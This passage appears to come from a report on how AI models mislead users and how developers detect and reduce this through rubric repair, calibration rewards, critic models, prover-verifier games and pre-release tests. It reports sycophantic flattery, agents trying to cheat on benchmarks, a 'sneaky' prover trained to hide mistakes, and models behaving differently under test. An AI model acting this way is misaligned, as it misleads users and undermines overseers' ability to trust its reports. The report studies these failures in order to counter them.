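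In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says it is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. Rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone identified the better answer 70.1% of the time on average. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker looked for loopholes without writing a full answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric. Training with RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

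The main limitation is that one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attacked the rubrics, confirmed the defects, made the repairs and reviewed them. If it mistakes a false medical claim for a true one, it won't add a criterion against that claim. Giving the judge that confirms defects a reference answer or an expert's notes would reduce this risk.

Rubric dropout makes a rubric's criteria harder to exploit without changing them. At each training step, it ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria, so a model that adds a standard summary or disclaimer to earn marks gets credit for it only some of the time. Within a step, the grader applies the same criteria to all answers to the same prompt, since otherwise an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

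*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and more expensive judge, graded the models on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
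|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the ordinary run at its peak was about 10 points better than the dropout runs later in training. A developer who has access to a strong judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak, while dropout is useful when it isn't clear where the peak is. Dropout rates of 30 to 50% generally worked best. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late average than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Each condition had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

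Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and in the experiments it further improved the stronger judge's scores. But dropout can't penalise an error that no criterion covers, so it complements RubricArmor rather than replacing it.

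### Helping human raters

Developers can also give human raters help from a model, such as a written critique of the answer they are judging. In an early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find errors in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to model-written code, described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Because the bugs were known, raters could check whether a critique had found the planted bug instead of relying on how convincing it sounded.

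CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each program. However, critiques that found more bugs also tended to include more false alarms, such as reports of bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed that there was a substantial one. Without critiques, second raters lowered their ratings enough to indicate a substantial problem in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and its critiques may have persuaded some people of faults that weren't there. The researchers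 also did not train a chat model on the assisted ratings, so the study doesn't show whether better reviews lead to more accurate answers.

Later work suggests that a model's conclusions can mislead raters even when its evidence helps them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked paid online workers to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker was more accurate than the workers overall, so they accepted its confident verdicts and gave people the uncertain cases. On the 280 most uncertain sentences, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted workers was right 71.3%.

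The researchers then varied what the workers saw. Showing them only search results and quotations raised average individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong. These two effects cancelled out, so there was no significant overall benefit. Showing workers arguments for both verdicts avoided the harm but also did not help.

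The fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Combining its confident verdicts with workers' majority votes raised accuracy to 89.3% when the workers were unassisted and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. But the assisted votes came from a later round, when many workers had more experience, so practice may explain part of the 2-point difference.

In a third round, unassisted workers were considerably more accurate than in the first, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing workers the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than those without help. Developers who give raters an assistant should therefore keep testing some raters without it, because help that benefits beginners can mislead them once they have more practice.

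## Can the model be trained to be less convincing when it is wrong?

Developers can train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, to state how sure it is, or to keep a correct answer when a user argues against it. The clearest measurements are for rewarding accurate confidence estimates, which almost eliminated miscalibration on questions like those in training but left a large calibration error on unfamiliar ones, and barely changed accuracy. Most of these methods affect how a model presents or defends an answer and can't supply a fact it never learned.

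### From a red-team case to a training example

A red-team case is a prompt together with a bad answer. To turn it into a preference pair, the developer samples more answers to the same prompt, finds a correct one and labels it the winner. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. For reinforcement learning, the developer keeps only the prompt and a grader to check answers, and the model writes new answers throughout training. Pairs take less work because someone has to check each answer only once, but the rejected answers gradually stop resembling what the model writes as it trains. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by grading the model's current answers, but it also lets the model exploit a flawed grader.

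If the preferred answer in every training pair is terse and correct and the rejected one is polished and wrong, the model may simply learn to write tersely. Adding polished correct answers and terse wrong ones removes that shortcut.

*Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes a way to make preference pairs without an answer key, for groups of AI agents that discuss a question while one of them tries to mislead the rest. The researchers collect the conversations in which an agent came under attack and sample several replies from its model. They label a reply "consistent" if it gives the same answer that the agent gave when no one attacked it, and "swayed" otherwise. DPO then trains the model to favour the consistent replies. This takes little work, but if the agent's original answer was wrong, the pair trains the model to defend the error.

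Another option is to write out the reply that the model should imitate. In a training example from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the question is whether the basketball team the Golden State Warriors is from San Francisco. Someone argues that the team began in Philadelphia, moved to San Francisco in 1962 and later changed its name to represent the whole state. The target reply says that the argument relies on "strategic repetition" and keeps the answer "Yes". But the dates are right, and the reply never explains why they don't change the answer. A model that imitates it could learn a stock dismissal that works equally well against a sound correction.

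### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting help, and training it only to accept persuasion made it worse at resisting. Its method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, uses preference pairs from branching dialogues between models, including some where the model should keep its answer and others where it should change it. The questions came from TriviaQA, and the gains carried over to other datasets.

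A tester can check for stubbornness by counting how often a model switches its answer in each direction, as Kim and Khashabi did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls switches from right to wrong regressive sycophancy and switches from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. Suppose three models each get 70 of 100 questions right at first. A user then argues for a wrong answer whenever the model is right, and for the right answer whenever it is wrong.

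| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 56 |
| Trained only to resist | 5% | 5% | 68 |
| Trained on both kinds of pair | 10% | 60% | 81 |

With only false objections, the stubborn model would have ranked first.

Results on progressive sycophancy, where a model switches to the correct answer after the user argues for it, need careful interpretation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses a language model to invent the user's supporting evidence even in these cases. A model that switches ends up right, but it was persuaded by a made-up source. Using real evidence for the correct answers would make it easier to tell good judgement from deference.

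This kind of training can make the final answer in a conversation more accurate, but it has no obvious effect on the model's first answer or on how certain that answer sounds.

### Why some failures should stay out of training

A model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) includes a conversation in which GPT-4, an older model, dated the first train in America to 1830. It kept that answer when the user simply disagreed, but gave in when the user cited a white paper from a "National Transportation Heritage Foundation" and testimony by a supposed chief historian. Developers who trained and tested a model only on plain disagreement would miss this weakness. To check for such gaps, they can leave a whole type of failure, such as giving in to invented authorities, out of training and use it only for testing.

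The test conversations also need to be independent. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, argues that once a model has refused to accept a false claim, it tends to keep refusing to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so ten arguments in one conversation don't count as ten separate tests. Cai erased the target model's memory between attempts while the attacking model kept a record of them, and simple, varied attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The dataset had only 50 items, and repeated attempts make a high total easier to reach. If each fresh attempt had a 25% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 94% of the time.

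*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most extensive evidence on transfer. In this study, AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models. Three of the ten concern misleading answers: giving in to a user's stated belief, making claims that a supplied source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

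For each failure, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. This scoring discourages methods that fix only one version of a problem. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

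The top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The improvement for sycophancy was limited. In two comparisons that tested parts of the system, the complete version closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Almost all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. Since no stronger model supplied the answers, the training probably made the model use knowledge it already had rather than adding any. The general tests also show that the model largely kept its accuracy, but they don't show an improvement.

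A high benchmark score is not enough, as one result illustrates. The researchers ran extra agents that had to propose more novel methods. The agents' method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary one, but did worse in Petri, an auditing tool that tests models in simulated conversations.

The agents also tried to cheat with 39 of their 1,601 methods. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in ten they used training data that copied a benchmark's format. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but their monitor may have missed other cheating.

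*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader concern that automated safety research could look compelling and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The risk is lower when a benchmark can check the result, as with known false claims.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The only way to reduce these errors without teaching the model more birthdays is to get it to decline to answer.

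Most benchmarks discourage models from saying "I don't know." A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

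$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is zero when *p*, the chance of being right, equals the threshold *t*, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. The paper lists the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would beat abstaining whenever the chance of being right was above 67%.

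Suppose two models know the same things. Both have a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 50. One always answers, and the other follows the rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Answers above 75% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 30 |

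An ordinary leaderboard would put the first model 20 points ahead. The second gives far fewer wrong answers, but it also withholds 20 right ones. A larger share of the answers it gives are right, but its knowledge is no better. The rule won't stop it from repeating a misconception when its confidence is high.

Stating the threshold in the prompt matters because the right level of caution depends on the use. Someone brainstorming may want any answer the model is at least 30% confident in, while someone checking a drug dose may want at least 95%. Testers can ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model makes fewer errors as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence by comparison.

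The penalty works only if the grader detects wrong answers. If it accepts a share *f* of them as correct, the model scores better by answering whenever *p* is above (*t* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). With *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.4, that threshold is about 0.58. With *f* = 0.75, it falls to zero, and the model should always guess. If the grader accepts wrong answers more often when they are polished, the model also gains by polishing its guesses. The rule is therefore safest where an answer key or a program does the grading.

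Kalai and colleagues propose changing how models are evaluated but report no training experiment. Developers could use the same scores as a reward, though the paper doesn't show how well a model would learn the rule or whether it would become too reluctant to answer.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Sometimes a user would rather have an answer with a 60% chance of being right than no answer, provided the model says how uncertain it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* from 0 to 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

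$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports 0.6, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it reports certainty, it scores 1 or −1, an average of 0.20. In general, the model gets the highest average score, *p*², by reporting the true probability *p*. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual chance that the answer is right.

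Both parts of the reward are necessary. If a developer rewards calibration alone, a model can deliberately answer wrongly, report zero confidence and get a perfect score. Even with both parts, a logarithmic penalty can favor deliberate errors. An answer with even odds of being correct and an accurate confidence report earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

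Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so an error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

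| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.37, as we would expect if its stated confidence were almost 100% every time. Its confidence also did not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

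The calibration reward raised the AUROC to 0.69, which means the trained model's confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent, though far from perfectly. A low calibration error alone would not show this. A model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

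The average gap was still 21 points on unfamiliar datasets. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A developer who trains a model on trivia can't assume that its stated confidence will be as reliable for medical advice.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than prompting. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. With the analysis, its error was 0.03, but its responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the correctness-only model.

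Results on mathematics were similar. The calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9% without it. In another version, the model first imitated 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

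The training therefore improved the model's statements of uncertainty much more than its answers. Better statements of confidence can still raise accuracy indirectly. When the model answered a question several times, giving more weight to the confident answers worked better than a simple majority vote.

Damani and colleagues measured the confidence the model reported after its answer, not the tone of its explanation. A model could report 40% confidence after three paragraphs that sound completely sure. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' confidence became more realistic when explanations reflected the model's own doubt, so wording the explanation to match the reported confidence might help. Damani and colleagues did not test whether readers became less likely to believe wrong answers.

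### Making mistakes easier to find

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. An early experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), showed why rewarding correct answers alone may not be enough. The researchers trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It got more problems right, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and were eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately.

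The researchers then trained the model in a game with a much smaller verifier. The larger model, called the prover, tries to convince the verifier, using correct solutions when its assigned role is "helpful" and wrong ones when it is "sneaky". In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers and examples from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it, and the prover's new solutions become examples for the next verifier.

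For each problem, the researchers compared the verifier's score for a solution with the average for the batch. A correct solution that scored 1.5 above average earned 1.5 in the helpful role and lost 1.5 in the sneaky role. For a wrong solution, the signs were reversed. Any solution that scored at or below average received −1, even if it suited the role. The helpful prover therefore lost a point for a correct solution that was too hard for the verifier to check.

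Over several rounds, the verifier generally became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. The contractors also judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct considerably more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

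The contractors' results don't show that they caught more of the helpful prover's remaining errors. If a prover's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the accuracy of a person who approves every solution rises by the same amount, unless the test contains a fixed share of wrong solutions. The share of the helpful prover's wrong solutions that contractors approved would be a more direct measure.

The sneaky prover's errors, meanwhile, became harder for contractors to spot. This finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, but it fits their examples, in which the prover's solutions first contained obvious mistakes and later only a single faulty step. Such solutions are useful for testing graders or training models to write critiques. However, both provers are the same model with different instructions, so a developer who released it would need to make sure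 that users couldn't get it to play the sneaky role.

The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Different settings might have changed these results. The method also relied on known answers to school mathematics problems, so it is much less clear how to use it for history or medical advice.

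Training a model to persuade can make it more misleading if the reward leaves out correctness. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model playing a prosecutor uses supplied evidence to persuade another model playing a juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Moving that belief from 0.3 to 0.8 earns 0.5, whether or not the evidence justifies it. Training made the prosecutor use misleading strategies more often, especially when the juror was harder to persuade. A more sceptical grader may therefore encourage more deception unless the reward also depends on whether the claims are true.

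## Do developers test for this before release?

Large developers test for factual errors before release, and some also test for sycophancy. But the tests they describe mostly count errors rather than measure how often people believe them. Developers also sometimes release a model despite warning signs in testing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite doubts among its own testers, and in October 2026 it released one that made more factual errors than the version it replaced.

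### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One person said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is fuller and describes how the reward changed. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

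OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

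Testing each signal separately can miss a problem that appears only when the signals are combined. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on a new signal that favours agreement, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the new signal has 15% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.91 to 0.73. If developers add three such signals at 15% each, the flattering answer wins by 0.79 to 0.73.

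OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes training runs that left out one change at a time, so they don't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Results from offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had tests for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

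OpenAI launched the update because users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

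OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) reported that the company opened a public hub for some of its safety results on 14 May 2025. The release process did not include research on emotional reliance in April, but by October OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a benchmark for it.

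The case is good evidence that user approval can override other warnings, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because OpenAI's two accounts include no error rates for the withdrawn version and no measure of whether users believed its mistakes.

### What recent system cards measure

A system card is a report that a developer publishes at a model's release, covering its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for factual errors on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

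These conversations are more realistic than invented questions because they come from real use. But a conversation enters the test only if a user noticed something wrong. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of clumsy and polished errors, and users flag 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the polished ones. Polished errors will then make up a tenth of the test. A grader that checks for any error can catch some that users missed, provided it recognises them.

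Two other tests cover false reports about the model's own work. In one, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, such as a claim to have checked something the model hadn't. In the other, a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, and the model failed if its final message didn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about four times as often as Astra on the first test and ten times as often on the second.

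OpenAI also adjusts its health scores for length. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate below that. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After it, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5. The adjustment removes some of the advantage of padding, which matters for rubrics that mostly reward including more information, but it penalizes true and false sentences of the same length equally.

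For Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic highlights an automated behavioural audit that puts the model through simulated conversations and tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on this audit. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the number of scenarios at roughly 2,000. A good overall result on so many kinds of behaviour is weak evidence about any one of them.

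*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, reports that Anthropic's audit tracked sycophancy and the invention of missing inputs, among other things. In separate tests, the model scored 80.0% for honesty about false premises, up from 76.0% for the best earlier model, and 95.4% for honesty under pressure, the same as before. For not inventing missing inputs, it scored 84.8% when it lacked a capability such as a tool, up from 61.8%, and 93.8% when it lacked needed context, up from 80.8%.

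In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination and sycophancy, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Tracking such responses is useful because a model trained not to flatter could become needlessly discouraging.

| Model and test | What counts as a failure | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, flagged conversations | Any factual error, or a repeat of the flagged one | OpenAI |
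| GPT-6 Astra, coding deception | A false report about the work | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, broken search tool | Not admitting that search was unavailable | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, behavioural audit | Unwanted behaviour in simulated scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, false premises | Dishonesty about a false premise | Anthropic |

Unlike the study by Wen and colleagues, none of these tests has people judge whether the model's wrong answers are correct. A model could therefore halve its error rate while its remaining errors became twice as convincing, and the scores would show only the lower error rate.

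Outsiders also tested both of the September models, but not necessarily for this. The Astra card's contents list includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but the only test under "Hallucinations" is OpenAI's own. The card has no separate heading for sycophancy among its health, hallucination and alignment tests, although a test under another name could cover it. METR and Frontier Design evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions external testing in connection with the model's ability to do AI research, which is separate from whether its answers mislead people.

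It is also hard to tell from these documents whether test results led to changes in training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to work ranging from the selection of pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning, but it does not connect the fall in factual errors to any particular change. A developer could show the connection by publishing the test result that prompted a change, the change itself and the results of a retest on new questions.

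Progress is easier to follow in the newer cards because some tests recur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both include the flagged conversations.

Expert review can find problems that these counts miss. As part of its biological risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams use the model on difficult scientific tasks. The company described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, such as citing literature with only shallow relevance and overestimating how new a minor variation was. A non-specialist could easily mistake both for signs of expertise. The exercise was not designed to measure how many readers the model would have misled.

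### Less flattery and more errors

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the updated model had higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six measures in OpenAI's safety document. The rates were still lower than those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| OpenAI's test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
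|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

In this case the tests detected the problem, and OpenAI published it but still released the model. OpenAI may have judged the new tone worth the loss in accuracy, or considered the older August model the relevant comparison. It gave the factual error rates only in a chart, so readers can't easily judge the size of the loss.

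The update also shows why sycophancy and accuracy need separate tests. Removing compliments doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, and shortening answers can remove useful qualifications along with padding. The documents don't show which change, if either, caused the extra errors. According to Infobae, the specialist site Mixed noted that OpenAI's release note had no comparative results for flattery, so the intended reduction in flattery is harder to verify than the increase in errors.

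### Leaderboards and style control

Developers also have a commercial reason to care about what people like, because news reports often introduce a model by its public ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), for example, cites the model's place on Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. If a developer trains several candidates and releases the one that wins the most votes, it is doing best-of-N sampling with whole models instead of single answers. Any weakness in the voters' judgement then influences which model the public receives.

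Arena's style control tries to separate a model's strength from the length and formatting of its answers. It adds them to the regression that turns votes into scores. In simplified form, with one style feature, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j+\gamma x)}}$$

Here *x* is how much longer or more heavily formatted answer *i* is than answer *j*, and γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. The regression can estimate γ because *x* varies across comparisons, even those between the same two models. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, γ for length will be positive.

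Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the extra length adds 0.50 to that lead, A's adjusted score is 0.09 below B's. The formula predicts that A would win only about 48% of votes if the answers had the same length, so B moves above A in the ranking.

The adjustment can't detect a false claim because the formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. If two answers have the same length and formatting, *x* is zero and the vote counts in full, even when voters chose a confident error over a correct answer. A confident tone can also win votes without changing an answer's length or formatting. Like other corrections for length, the adjustment can penalize useful detail.

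A ranking based on known answers creates a better incentive. Tom's Hardware suggests that a low hallucination score could become a selling point, and reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100 to lead the AA-Omniscience index, which is run by an outside organisation, Artificial Analysis. The index tracks both knowledge and hallucinations. Like the system-card tests, it measures what models get wrong but not whether people notice the errors.

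### When the model writes differently under test

All these tests rely on a model answering test questions roughly as it answers users. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it the same tasks in two wordings, one like an exam that asked it to show its work and one like an everyday request for just the answer.

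On arithmetic and similar problems, the exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters on average. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium reasoning setting and 12 at the high one. With 50 runs per condition, a 12-point gain is only six more correct answers, so it could be due to chance. On code repairs at the high setting, the exam wording made the model follow the required format 26 percentage points more often, but the code didn't pass the checks any more often.

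Another comparison used prompts that praised either caution or confidence. Praise for caution led to four confident wrong answers, compared with eight for praise of confidence. In each group of 24 answers, three or four contained hedging when the prompt praised caution, compared with one when it praised confidence. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that release tests with prompts that encourage caution could make a model look better calibrated than it is in ordinary use.

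The experiment does not show that the model recognised a test. The exam prompts asked for visible steps, which accounts for some of the extra length. A cleaner comparison would use prompts that request the same kind of answer and differ only in the signs that someone is testing the model. It would also include more models, since results from one small open model may not apply to a system like Astra.

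OpenAI looks for a related problem, which its card calls "metagaming", by reading the reasoning that Astra writes before it answers. Metagaming means reasoning about how a grader will score or monitor the work instead of only doing the task. This check can find metagaming that the model writes down, but not a change in style that leaves no trace in the reasoning. Testers can look for such a change by mixing known questions into prompts that resemble ordinary use, then comparing the length, hedging and accuracy of the answers with those from the formal test.
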